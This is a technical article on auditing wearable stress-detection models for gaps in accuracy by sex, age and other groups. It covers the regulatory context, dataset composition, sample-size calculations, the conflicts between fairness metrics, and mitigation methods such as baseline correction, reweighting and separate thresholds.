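Whether a wearable counts as a wellness product or a medical device depends as much on the maker's claims as on the sensor. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) gives the example of a wearable that estimates blood glucose. It can qualify as a wellness product if it shows users how food affects them and warns people with diabetes or pre-diabetes not to use it. A company may also offer information about stress but may not claim to screen for a disease or alert people to one, according to Mondaq's *Digital Health Policy*. A daily stress score is therefore normally a wellness product, while an alert for depression or an anxiety disorder would be a medical device.

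None of the conditions Cooley lists concerns accuracy by sex, age or skin tone. The validation condition probably doesn't apply to a stress score from 0 to 100, because clinicians use no equivalent number. Under this policy, a company can sell such a score without checking whether it works as well for women as for men.

The FDA expects more from medical devices. In guidance from 2014 and 2017, it recommended that makers analyse clinical results by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and a January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices recommends reporting performance for such groups. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* points out that FDA guidance is not law. Makers still have some reason to follow it, because the agency can ask for more data before it allows a device onto the market.

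## How to test a stress model for group differences

The AI Act doesn't prescribe a fairness measure, and the FDA only recommends reporting results by group, so whoever audits a stress model has to decide whom to test it on, which errors to count and how large a gap is acceptable. It is best to decide this before seeing any results, because someone who tries enough groups and measures can usually find a combination that makes the model look either fair or biased.

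### Who is in the test set

Much of the published evidence on stress detection comes from WESAD, a dataset of 15 people. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* reviewed 134 studies of students from 2020 to 2025, and half of them used WESAD. Thirty-seven of the 134 did not report how many participants were women or men, and only four justified their sample size.

*Introducing WESAD, a Multimodal Dataset for Wearable Stress and Affect Detection* (Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of 17 graduate students at a Bosch research centre. Sensors failed for two, leaving 15 participants (12 men and three women) with an average age of 27.5. The invitation excluded anyone who was pregnant, smoked heavily or had a mental, chronic or cardiovascular illness. An audit on WESAD therefore provides no evidence about those groups or about older people, and very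 little about women.

Many other datasets exist, but researchers rarely use them. *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) for Stress Detection* (Liu and Ning, 2026) lists 26 public datasets with skin conductance recordings, but the 22 studies it reviews used only nine of them. *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals* (Chatzaki and Tsiknakis, 2025) describes 32 open datasets on stress and emotion. Twelve have more men, seven have more women, nine are roughly balanced and four have no figures. Only three have an average age or age range above 30, and most have no information on ethnicity.

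| Dataset | Women | Men | Average age or range | Source of stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | 3 | 12 | 27.5 | TSST |
| SWELL-KW | 8 | 17 | 25 | Office work with time pressure and interruptions |
| StressID | 18 | 47 | 29 | Mental tasks and public speaking |
| BESST | 21 | 69 | 19–26 | Memory task and hand immersion |
| VerBIO | 23 | 32 | 22 | Public speaking |
| MMSD | 38 | 36 | 34 | Mental tasks and computer work |
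| Ulm-TSST | 49 | 20 | 18–39 | TSST |
| Nurse | 15 | 0 | 30–55 | Hospital shifts during the pandemic |
| WorkStress3D | 7 | 13 | 38 | Ordinary office days |

MMSD looks like the best choice for comparing women and men, since it is balanced and includes cortisol samples. Chatzaki and Tsiknakis described it as available to researchers, but ten months later Liu and Ning listed it as unreleased.

Combining datasets can add people from an underrepresented group without making the comparison fair. An auditor could add the 15 female nurses to WESAD and have 18 women and 12 men. But Liu and Ning cite a study in which the same features and classifier were 66.3% accurate on one dataset and 92.9% accurate on another. A gap between the nurses and the men in WESAD could therefore come from the hospital, the labels or the length of the recording. Each dataset in a combined test should include both groups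 so that the auditor can compare them within the same dataset.

According to *Personalized Stress Detection Using Biosignals from Wearables*, only two of 32 studies that developed personalised models had an adequate balance of women and men. The average study had 40 participants.

Even researchers who have suitable data rarely compare groups. *A Framework for Designing Fair Ubiquitous Computing Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of a leading wearable-computing journal, the *Proceedings of the ACM on Interactive, Mobile, Wearable and Ubiquitous Technologies*. The review found that 5% of the papers published from 2018 to 2022 assessed fairness. The current version of *(Un)fair devices* (Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023), which covers papers up to 2025, found 89 such papers, still 5% of everything the journal published.

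The criterion was easy to meet, because it required only a numerical comparison of performance by a characteristic such as age, gender or weight. But the 5% is a share of all papers, including those with no model of people to assess. Among the 957 papers that matched the search terms, the share was 9%. A keyword search can also miss papers, but when the reviewers read one issue of 56 papers by hand, they found seven that qualified, and the search had found all seven.

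Among the qualifying papers that reported gender, the average sample was 31% female. Only about one in ten reported race, and 89% of their participants were White. The same group's *The State of Algorithmic Fairness in Mobile Human-Computer Interaction* (2023) found a similar rate at a conference on mobile devices, where 14 of 261 papers qualified and none of the 14 reported race.

It is unclear whether laboratory tests hide group differences. In *(Un)fair devices*, about 30% of laboratory studies found no bias, compared with 5% of studies in daily life. In the conference papers, bias was more common in laboratory studies (33%) than in daily-life studies (22%), but 14 papers are too few to establish a pattern. A watch maker should still test in daily life, because that is where people will use the watch.

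### How many people the test needs

Suppose a model's sensitivity is 0.885 for men and 0.655 for women, as in the earlier example of a smaller heart rate response. The number of independent stress episodes needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The formula gives 49 episodes per group.

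Windows from the same person are not independent, however. If a model misses one of a woman's stressed windows, perhaps because her heart rate hardly rises, it will probably miss others. The required number must therefore be multiplied by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of stressed windows per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. With ten windows each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The test then needs 182 windows per group, which means 19 women and 19 men.

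| Sensitivity in the two groups | Independent episodes per group | Windows per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.885 and 0.655 | 49 | 182 | 19 |
| 0.885 and 0.785 | 213 | 789 | 79 |
| 0.885 and 0.835 | 752 | 2,783 | 279 |

Four of the datasets listed above have at least 19 women and 19 men, and StressID is one woman short. None has enough people to reliably detect a gap of ten percentage points.

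The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and an auditor should estimate the real value from a pilot study. At a correlation of 0.1, the auditor would need ten people per group to detect the largest gap in the table, and at 0.6 they would need 32. If one window in ten is stressful, the auditor must record about 100 windows from each person to get ten stressed ones.

Recording people for longer reduces uncertainty only up to a limit. If windows from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of them gives only as much information as about 3.3 independent episodes (1/0.3). The three women in WESAD would therefore give the equivalent of no more than about ten episodes, however long they were recorded. If the model detected 88.5% of their stressed windows, the margin of error would still be about 20 percentage points either way.

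Overlapping windows make a dataset look much larger than it is. Schmidt and colleagues used 60-second windows for the heart and skin signals and started a new one every quarter of a second. Ten minutes of stress gives more than 2,000 such windows per person, but only ten that do not overlap. Liu and Ning describe a study on WESAD in which a new window started every 30 seconds instead. The F1 score of every classifier rose by more than 11 percentage points, which the researchers attributed to less repetition between neighbouring windows.

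To calculate a confidence interval, an auditor can resample people instead of windows:

1. Draw 19 women at random from the 19 in the test, allowing repeats, and keep all of each woman's windows together.
2. Do the same for the men.
3. Calculate the difference in sensitivity.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

For a gap of 0.23, the interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.39. Resampling individual windows would give about 0.15 to 0.31, which is far too narrow. Resampling participants is still unreliable for very small groups. With three women, it can produce only ten different combinations, and one draw in nine would consist of the same woman three times.

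To show that a model works equally well for both groups, the auditor has to choose a margin in advance and show that the gap between the groups is smaller than that margin. If the true sensitivity were 0.885 in both groups, showing that the two sensitivities differ by less than ten percentage points would take about 65 people per group, under the same assumptions.

Researchers must also choose the model's features, scaling and threshold without using data from the people in the test. Liu and Ning found that four of their 22 studies broke this rule, or five counting a study that scaled its features using the whole dataset. One of these used the test labels to construct its features and reported 100% accuracy.

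 One had used the test labels to construct its features and reported an accuracy of 100%.

### What to measure

Researchers use several definitions of fairness, and a model can meet one and fail another:

- Demographic parity means that the model flags the same share of periods in each group.
- Equal opportunity means that sensitivity is the same in each group.
- Equalised odds, as defined earlier, requires equal specificity as well.
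- Calibration means that a score corresponds to the same probability of stress in each group. Of the periods that score 0.7, for example, 70% should be stressful for women and for men.
- The four-fifths rule requires the lower group's flag rate to be at least 80% of the higher group's. It comes from US guidelines on hiring, where it applies to the share of applicants an employer selects.

Suppose women are stressed in 40% of periods and men in 20%, and the model has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 for both.

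| In 1,000 periods per group | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Stressful periods | 400 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 320 | 160 |
| False alarms | 60 | 80 |
| Share of periods flagged | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.88 |

This model satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds but not demographic parity. It also fails the four-fifths rule, because men's rate of 0.24 is only 63% of women's 0.38. To pass the rule without missing more stress, the developer would have to raise men's false alarms from 80 to 144, which would make the model worse for men and no better for women.

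A company usually has no labels once a watch is on sale, but it can still compare how often the model flags each group. A large difference is a reason to investigate, but it cannot show whether the model is wrong. *FairHealth* (Yesmin, 2026) reports a flag-rate ratio of 0.23 between the sexes for a model that detects heart attacks from ECGs, and treats anything below 0.80 as unfair. If heart attacks were much more common in one sex among those patients, even an accurate model could have a low ratio.

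The four-fifths rule can hide a large difference in missed stress when it is applied to sensitivity. Sensitivities of 0.98 and 0.90 have a ratio of 0.92, which is well above the 0.8 threshold, yet the model misses stress five times as often in the second group. An audit should therefore report both rates and the difference between them, as well as any ratio.

Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing false-negative rates, the share of real cases a model misses, between groups when a model screens for depression. This is equivalent to testing for equal opportunity, which compares sensitivity, because the false-negative rate is one minus sensitivity. The test suits uses where missed cases do most of the harm, but it doesn't measure false alarms.

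The choice of measure has affected whether models appear fair. *Machine Learning Fairness for Depression Detection using EEG Data* (2025) tested three algorithms on three datasets. Most of the models satisfied equal opportunity and had similar accuracy for women and men, but they usually failed equalised odds. Comparing only sensitivity would have missed these failures. *Toward Mitigating Sex Bias in Pilot Trainees' Stress and Fatigue Modeling* (2024) used both demographic parity and equalised odds to compare the sexes. Equalised odds is the better default for stress, because demographic parity would penalise a model for detecting a real difference in how often women and men are stressed.

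Zhang and colleagues point out that no measure has an agreed limit beyond which a model is unfair. The developer has to set a limit for the intended use and explain it. A gap of five percentage points might be acceptable in a breathing app but not in an alert for patients at risk.

### Which measures can hold together

If stress is equally common in both groups, a model can satisfy all of these definitions at once. If it is not, some of them conflict. Let p be the share of periods that are stressful. Then

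flag rate = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

When sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, the flag rates can be equal only if p is also the same in both groups or if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, in which case the model is no better than flagging at random.

A similar formula applies to precision:

precision / (1 − precision) = [p / (1 − p)] × [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)]

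The last part is 8 for both groups in the example, so a flag multiplies the odds of stress by eight. Women start with higher odds (400 to 600, compared with 200 to 800 for men), so a flag is more often correct for them. Precision can be equal only if the model raises no false alarms.

| Goal, if stress is more common in women | Can a useful model achieve it? | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds and demographic parity | No | Flag rates of 0.38 and 0.24 |
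| Equalised odds and equal precision | Only with no false alarms | Precision of 0.84 and 0.67 |
| Equal opportunity and demographic parity | Yes, with lower specificity for men | Men's specificity falls to 0.725 |
| Equal opportunity and equal precision | Yes, with higher specificity for men | Men's specificity rises to 0.963 |

Calibration conflicts with equalised odds for the same reason. If equalised odds holds at every threshold, a score of 0.7 changes the odds of stress by the same factor in both groups. Because women's odds start higher, that score means a higher probability of stress for a woman than for a man. A developer can correct the scores so that each one means the same probability in both groups, but a shared threshold will then usually produce different error rates.

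To check calibration, an auditor can sort periods into bands by score and compare the share of stressful periods in each band between groups. If the scores are probabilities, the auditor can also check whether that share matches the score. A watch's score of 70 out of 100 does not mean a 70% probability of stress, so the auditor can check only whether a score of 70 corresponds to the same share of stressful periods in each group.

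### A second kind of label

A gap between groups can depend on the kind of label, so an audit should repeat the comparison with a second kind. This is possible with WESAD, where Schmidt and colleagues used the task as the label but participants also filled in questionnaires five times during the session. They rated how stressed, frustrated, happy and sad they felt on a five-point scale, and answered six questions about anxiety.

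The auditor keeps the model's flags the same and changes only the labels. Each questionnaire in WESAD covers a whole stage of the experiment, so the auditor first has to combine the flags from that stage, for example by taking the share of windows flagged. The audit should also report how often each group counts as stressed under each label, and how often the two labels agree within each group. If they agree on 90% of stages for men but only 70% for women, a gap in sensitivity may come more from the labels than from the model.

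*Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments* compared people's own ratings with clinicians' ratings. With either type of rating, the share of people classed as cases did not differ significantly between demographic groups, but the paper warns that differences might appear in a larger or different sample. Clinicians' ratings can be biased too, so neither type is automatically the right label.

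If the two labels give different results, the auditor should report both results and state which label is closer to what the product is advertised to measure. If a watch notifies people that they "feel stressed", its output should match their own ratings, regardless of how well it matches the task labels.

### Missing data and exclusions

A model can be equally accurate on the data it receives and still detect less stress in one group, because it receives less usable data. If periods without a usable signal count as missed,

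share of stress detected = share of stressed periods with a usable signal × sensitivity

Suppose sensitivity is 0.85 for both men and women when the signal is usable, but the signal is usable in 95% of men's stressed periods and 80% of women's. The watch then detects 81% of all men's stressed periods and 68% of women's. An ordinary audit would miss this difference because it leaves out periods without a usable signal.

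Such a difference is plausible because, as Yfantidou and colleagues note, devices may fit poorly on smaller wrists, which are more common among women and children. *Understanding Missing Data Bias in Longitudinal Mental Stress Detection* (2024) found in two long-term datasets that models worked less well for people with more missing data. Filling the gaps with estimates generally helped, but performance fell sharply when more than half the data were missing. These results do not compare women with men.

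Researchers often don't explain how they handled missing data. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* counted 17 long-term studies from 2020 to 2022, only two of which explained this clearly. One discarded every day with more than 25% of the sensor data missing, and filled the remaining gaps with the person's average for that day. A rule like this could remove more days from a group whose watches fit badly. Filling gaps with an average also hides the rises and falls that a stress detector needs.

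People can also drop out of a study. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark for models that use wearable data, cites a review of fully online studies in which the median completion rate was 48% among the 27 that reported it. If stressed people are more likely to drop out, and more so in one group than another, comparing the remaining participants will be misleading.

For each group, an audit should therefore report how many people were recruited, wore the device, gave usable signals and labels, and were tested. Small losses can matter. Schmidt and colleagues do not state the sex of the two people whose sensors failed. If both were women, WESAD lost two of its five women and none of its 12 men.

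### Combinations of attributes

Separate comparisons by sex and by age can miss a problem that affects only some combinations of the two. Suppose sensitivity is 0.9 for younger women and older men, but 0.7 for older women and younger men. With equal numbers in each group, sensitivity averages 0.8 for women, men, younger people and older people.

The number of groups grows quickly, though. Two sexes, three age bands and three ranges of skin tone make 18 groups. At 19 people each, the test needs 342 people, which is only enough to detect a gap as large as the one between 0.885 and 0.655.

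Chance also produces more apparent gaps when there are more groups. *OpenMHC* reports the result for the group a model serves worst, which is useful because an average can hide it. But if the true sensitivity were 0.8 in all 18 groups, and each group had 19 people with ten stressed windows each, the lowest measured sensitivity would still be about 0.70 on average. The auditor should name the most important combinations in advance, treat gaps in the others as leads to investigate, and check any surprising gap on new people.

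Some characteristics need their own study design:

- Menstrual cycle phase: test the same women in both the follicular and the luteal phase. Each woman is then her own comparison, so differences between people cancel out and the test needs fewer participants.
- Hormonal contraception: compare users with non-users of similar age, and record the type of contraceptive.
- Menopause: compare women of similar age before and after it, and include men of the same ages to help separate menopause from ageing.
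- Medication: recruit people who take beta blockers and other relevant drugs instead of excluding them, and compare them with people of similar age who do not.

Chatzaki and Tsiknakis note that stress research has neglected people aged 35 to 65, the range in which most women reach menopause. An auditor who recruits only students cannot study menopause.

Participants should be able to decline questions about hormones and medication and still take part, because this information is sensitive. The auditor should also avoid publishing results for very small groups. If a company tests its own staff and only one of them is pregnant, colleagues could easily work out whose result it is.

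Yfantidou and colleagues suggest generating artificial data for demographic combinations that are too rare to recruit, but warn that the methods are still experimental. Artificial recordings can help find software faults, but they cannot show how well a model works for a group because they reproduce only what their makers already know about that group.

### A one-page checklist

Before the test:

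1. State what the model is for, who will use it and whether a miss or a false alarm does more harm.
2. Choose the groups, the main measure and the largest acceptable gap.
3. Calculate how many people each group needs, allowing for repeated windows from the same person.
4. Recruit people who resemble the intended users, including older people and those who take medication. Record sex and gender separately.
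5. Keep everyone in the test out of training, feature selection, scaling and the choice of threshold.

During the analysis:

6. Use one model for everyone, with the settings that the product will have.
7. Report sensitivity, specificity, precision and flag rate for each group, with the number of people and the share of periods labelled stressful.
8. Check whether the same score means the same probability of stress in each group.
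9. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling people, not windows.
10. Repeat the comparison with a second kind of label.
11. Report signal quality, missing data, dropouts and exclusions by group, and count periods with no usable signal.
12. Examine the combinations chosen in advance, and hormonal status and medication where consent and numbers allow.

After the test:

13. Publish the gaps that the test could not have detected as well as those it found.
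14. Repeat the audit whenever the sensor, the software or the users change.

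## Ways to reduce the differences

An audit can show that a model misses more stress in one group, but the developer has to find the cause before choosing a remedy. Subtracting each person's resting heart rate will help if women's hearts simply beat faster at rest, but not if their heart rates rise less under stress.

| Fault | What can repair it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Groups differ in resting level | Comparing each person with their own baseline | A calm recording from every user |
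| One group reacts less strongly | A clearer signal; a separate threshold helps a little | New hardware or slower alerts; more false alarms |
| A signal rises in one group and falls in the other | Separate models, or tuning to the individual | Training data from each group, or labels from each user |
| Too few training examples from one group | Recruiting more people; reweighting as a stopgap | Time and money; less stable results |
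| A sensor reads one group less well | A better sensor or fit | Hardware and battery life |
| Labels understate one group's stress | Better labels | More questions for volunteers |

Some methods close a gap by making the model worse for the group it served better. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down. In the earlier example with sensitivities of 0.885 for men and 0.655 for women, a developer could make them equal by discarding 26% of men's alerts at random. The model would then miss more stress in men without detecting any more in women.

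Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. With a minimum sensitivity of 0.8, the developer would lower women's threshold from 6 beats to 3.8 and leave men's unchanged. But false alarms in women's calm periods would nearly double, from 11.5% to 22.4%.

### Comparing each person with their own baseline

The simplest correction is

corrected value = (reading − person's resting average) / person's resting standard deviation

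Subtracting each person's baseline removes differences in resting level, and dividing by their standard deviation removes differences in how much the signal ordinarily varies, but neither step makes a weak reaction stronger. If two people both have a standard deviation of 5 beats per minute, a rise of 12 becomes 2.4 and a rise of 8 becomes 1.6, so a shared threshold still misses more stress in people with the smaller rise.

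Dividing by each person's usual rise under stress makes everyone's average rise 1, but it does not solve this because it divides the noise by the same number. The standard deviation becomes 0.42 for people whose heart rates rise by 12 beats and 0.63 for people whose heart rates rise by 8. With a threshold of 0.5, accuracy is 0.885 and 0.788 respectively, the same as with separate thresholds.

Researchers calculate the baseline in several ways. *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing* (Xiao, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) took it from the first minute of a calm session. *Personalized PPG Normalization based on Subject Heartbeat in Resting State Condition* (Gasparini, Grossi and colleagues, 2022) rescaled the pulse signal according to each person's resting heart rate, which made it easier to tell mental effort from relaxation on two datasets.

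A short baseline can be imprecise. If 30-second readings vary by 5 beats, the average of two will typically be off by about 3.5. *The Effect of Person-Specific Biometrics in Improving Generic Stress Predictive Models* (Nkurikiyeyezu, Yokokubo and Lopez, 2019) limited the influence of false readings by subtracting the median and dividing by the distance between the upper and lower quartiles. A developer could apply the same formula to each person separately, so that one false reading would barely change the scale.

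Published results may overstate how much per-user scaling helps in live use. *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration* (2026) points out that scaling by a user's complete recording uses data from after the moment the model is assessing. A watch could instead use fixed values from the training group, but these would not correct for differences between people.

A baseline can also be wrong because the wearer was already stressed when it was recorded. Suppose a person's heart rate averages 70 beats per minute at rest and 82 under stress, but they set up the watch during a stressful month, when their resting rate averages 78. Their heart rate under stress will then average only 4 beats above the recorded baseline. If the watch's threshold for stress is 6 beats above baseline, it detects 34% of this person's stress instead of 88.5%.

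If 30% of women and 15% of men set up their watches in such a month, average sensitivity would be 0.72 for women and 0.80 for men, so the correction would have removed one gap and created another. Updating the baseline continually doesn't solve this, because lasting stress gradually becomes part of the baseline. Basing it on sleep or the calmest hours of several weeks should help, but a person who has been stressed for months may have no calm weeks to record.

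### Sex as an input, separate models and separate thresholds

Training separate models for women and men can account for a signal that rises under stress in one sex and falls in the other. Using one model with a separate threshold for each sex requires much less data, because only one number differs, but it cannot account for such opposite responses. Adding sex as an input to a model that sums weighted signals has the same effect as using separate thresholds, because it adds a constant to the score of everyone of one sex.

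The main drawback of separate models is that each learns from fewer people. In the earlier learning curve, limited data add 0.5/√n to the error rate. If the training data contain 400 examples from men and 100 from women, a women's model would have an error of 0.212 + 0.050, or 0.262. If women's stress looks similar enough to men's for a shared model to learn from all 500 examples, its error for women would be 0.230 + 0.022, or 0.252. The women's model would have a lower error than the shared model with unlimited data, but it would be less accurate for women until the developer had about 165 examples from them.

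Using group information can also reduce the overall error while making predictions worse for some groups. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) predicted sleep apnoea, a disorder of breathing during sleep, with and without sex and age group as inputs.

| Group | People | Error without sex and age | Error with sex and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
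| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

These are errors on the training data, but the researchers saw the same effects on test data. Error fell most for women under 30, who had the highest error under the original model, and rose for men under 30 and women over 60.

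This can happen when a model adds one amount for being female and another for being young, because it cannot represent a combination whose effect differs from the sum of the two. In an invented example from the same paper, all young men and older women have a condition, and no young women or older men do. A model that doesn't use sex or age predicts that nobody has it and makes 50 errors among 101 people. The best additive model makes only 24 errors, but all are on young women, for whom the simpler model was always right.

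Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend checking that every group does at least as well as it would with a generic model, and that no group would get better predictions by giving a false answer about itself. If a group does worse than it would with the generic model, the developer can use the generic model for that group.

In four of six clinical datasets, a standard model with group inputs had a statistically significant failure for at least one group. Some of these failures could be due to chance, because the researchers used a 10% significance level and tested several groups in each dataset. Fully separate models avoided some of the failures but caused others.

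### People whom a sex setting does not fit

A sex setting is a proxy for hormone levels, body size and habits of reporting stress, which do not always go together. A transgender woman who takes oestrogen may have hormone levels typical of women and a heart size more typical of men. A transgender man who does not take testosterone may differ from other men in both hormone levels and heart size. Some intersex people fit neither the typical male nor the typical female pattern, and a non-binary user may have no accurate answer to choose.

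Developers have little basis for deciding which model suits any of these users, because most stress datasets record sex or gender in a single field with two options. Assigning everyone by either sex at birth or gender identity would be a guess. The problem extends to many other users, because a model for women averages over all the hormonal states described earlier.

A product that asks users their sex should let them skip the question and get a generic model that the developer has tested. It should also let them change their answer without losing their history. In many cases, a direct measurement would be more useful than knowing someone's sex. For example, women's and men's resting heart rates overlap heavily, so a person's own resting rate is more informative for a detector than their sex. Hormone treatment may change that rate, and a new baseline would capture the change without the user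 having to explain it.

### Tuning a model to the individual

Nkurikiyeyezu and colleagues tested a way to personalise a model without building a new one for each user. They added some labelled data from new users to a large pool of other people's data and retrained the model on the mixture. On SWELL, the office-work dataset listed earlier, the model had to use heart rate variability to distinguish between normal work, time pressure and interruptions.

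The researchers set aside four people, using half of each person's data for calibration and half for testing. Accuracy was 37.5% with no calibration data, close to the 33% expected from guessing. It rose to 61.6% with ten samples per person and 93.9% with 100.

However, the samples overlapped heavily. Each covered five minutes of heartbeats, and the next began one beat later. SWELL had about 8,200 samples per person. If 100 calibration samples were spread evenly among them, every test sample would be within about 41 beats of a calibration sample. At 75 beats a minute, those two samples would share almost 90% of their heartbeats. Each working condition also lasted a long time, so the model could have succeeded by recognising the part of the session instead of the stress. Calibrating with 100 samples from one week would probably help much less with detecting stress in a later week.

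*Analysing the Performance of Stress Detection Models on Consumer-Grade Wearable Devices* (Ninh, Smyth and colleagues, 2022) compared models trained on one person with models trained on other people, using skin conductance from 35 participants in three datasets. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was about 0.24 higher for the personal models. However, the test favoured personal models, because it split each person's data windows between training and testing, and neighbouring windows overlapped by half.

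Neither study reports results by sex, but one finding suggests that individual tuning could help the people for whom a generic model is least accurate. On SWELL, the standard deviation of accuracy between people was 19.9 percentage points for the generic model and 0.5 for models trained on each person's own data. Overlapping samples probably exaggerate this improvement, but the gap does narrow by raising the lowest accuracies rather than lowering the highest.

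A personal model requires labels from its user, so people who ignore the questions don't get one. If a user under-reports stress, the model learns to underestimate it, which would reproduce any difference between women and men in willingness to admit stress. Simon and Chetouani's method, described earlier, avoids asking users for labels, but its measured gain was small.

### Tuning a model to a group

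In their MyHeart Counts study, Yfantidou and colleagues tested tuning a model to demographic groups rather than to individuals, which they also call personalisation. They retrained the last layer of their step-predicting neural network separately for groups such as women, men, and people with or without diabetes. The dataset had about one woman for every five men.

The measure of bias was the share of one group that the model predicted would be highly active, divided by the same share for the other group. Leaving sex, age and health conditions out of the inputs did not remove the bias, because walking patterns reveal much of the same information. Tuning models to particular groups often increased the bias and did not significantly improve performance. The model for people with diabetes predicted low activity for all of them, including those who were active.

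This ratio, like the flag-rate ratios described earlier, does not measure error, because women in the data may really have walked less than men. The result for diabetes is more worrying, because the model replaced individual differences with a group average. A stress model tuned to women or men could do the same if one group's labels contained little stress. The study does not show that tuning to individuals has this effect.

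### Giving one group more weight

Reweighting makes errors on one group count for more during training. Panchumarthi, Kataria and colleagues (2025), in *FairTune*, tested two versions on a large model that estimates heart rate from the optical pulse. In the simpler version, each example gets the weight

weight = 1 / (2 × group's share of the data)

If 80% of the training examples come from men, each man's example gets a weight of 0.625 and each woman's gets 2.5, so the two sexes have equal total influence. In the earlier heart rate example, this weighting would have the same effect as training on equal numbers of women and men. Accuracy would rise for women and fall for men, but would not change if the detector subtracted resting heart rates.

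The other version, called GroupDRO, repeatedly checks which group has the larger error and gives it more weight. The formula in *FairTune* rescales the errors so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With two groups, the one with the larger error gets the same extra weight whether the gap is a tenth of a beat or ten beats. This could make training overshoot once the groups' errors are nearly equal.

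Panchumarthi and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which a second network predicts a person's gender from the main model's internal features and the main model is trained to make those predictions less accurate. They used recordings from wristbands, smartphone cameras and intensive care monitors. The table shows some of the median errors in beats per minute, first with ordinary training and then with reweighting.

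| Training data → test data | Method | Men's error | Women's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone → smartphone | GroupDRO | 11.5 → 11.0 | 8.4 → 10.8 | 3.2 → 0.2 |
| Intensive care → intensive care | GroupDRO | 11.4 → 12.2 | 8.8 → 10.9 | 2.6 → 1.3 |
| Wristband → smartphone | Equal influence | 20.6 → 14.1 | 17.9 → 12.8 | 2.4 → 1.3 |
| Smartphone → intensive care | GroupDRO | 24.2 → 19.0 | 25.1 → 20.9 | 0.9 → 1.9 |
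| Intensive care → smartphone | GroupDRO | 16.2 → 36.1 | 21.1 → 37.9 | 4.9 → 2.0 |

On the smartphone data, GroupDRO almost eliminated the gap, but about four fifths of the reduction came from larger errors for women. On the intensive care data, it halved the gap but made readings worse for both sexes. In the table, GroupDRO improved readings for both sexes only when the researchers trained on smartphone data and tested on intensive care data. The gap widened in that test, so a developer who looked only at the gap would reject the result.

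*FairTune* states that the three methods consistently reduced gaps when the training and test data came from different sources, but its figures show a reduction in only seven of 18 such comparisons. In three of the seven, errors rose for both sexes. In another three, all trained on wristband data and tested on smartphone data, errors fell for both sexes, but results with ordinary training varied so much that the improvement is uncertain.

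Reweighting also had almost no effect when the data were already balanced. Women supplied 51% of the smartphone recordings, so giving women and men equal weight left both errors unchanged to the second decimal place. Something other than unequal numbers of recordings must have caused the remaining gap.

### Training for patterns that hold across people

Xiao and colleagues tried to make a stress model rely only on patterns that hold for everyone. They treated each volunteer as a separate environment and penalised the neural network for using features whose relation to stress changed from person to person. They then ranked the network's connections by importance for each volunteer, kept those important for every volunteer, set the rest to zero and retrained. They repeated this several times, so removed connections could return.

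The researchers trained the model on wristband data from 32 healthy people. They tested it on 14 other healthy people and on people with opioid use disorder, either before or after a daily dose of methadone. Balanced accuracy for the healthy group was 0.837, compared with 0.767 with ordinary training. For people with opioid use disorder, it averaged 0.750, compared with 0.671 with ordinary training.

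This is the clearest case of levelling up among the experiments described here, since both groups gained, but the gap between them fell only from 0.096 to 0.087. The groups were defined by a health condition, so the result is only indirect evidence about sex or age.

Training for invariance would also tend to discard a signal that rises under stress in women and falls in men, because its relation to stress is not the same in both groups. Both groups would then lose information that separate models for each group or person could use.

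Another approach is multitask learning, in which one model learns several related predictions at once. *Bias Reducing Multitask Learning on Mental Health Prediction* (Zanna, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) found bias by age, income, ethnicity and whether participants were born in the United States when predicting anxiety from ECG recordings. Multitask learning reduced this bias more than reweighting did. But *U-Fair* (Cheong, Bangar and colleagues, 2025) found inconsistent results for depression, because learning one task sometimes made the model worse at another. Combining the tasks with gender-based reweighting partly solved this problem.

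### Moving the threshold

A developer can adjust thresholds after training, without changing the model. *Toward Mitigating Sex Bias in Pilot Trainees' Stress and Fatigue Modeling* uses this method. Its model predicted whether a student was training as a pilot, rather than detecting stress as the title suggests. The inputs were sex, age and answers to questionnaires about stress, sleep and fatigue, with no sensor data.

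After removing incomplete answers, the researchers had 48 students, including nine female pilots. Setting a separate threshold for each sex to approach equalised odds cut the share of female pilots that the model missed from 20.0% to 2.8%, while the share for men rose from 3.8% to 4.3%. The method mainly helped the worse-served group on this measure, but the paper does not give false alarm rates for each sex. The reported statistical significance comes from 30 repetitions on the same few students, so it is weak evidence that the method would work for new ones.

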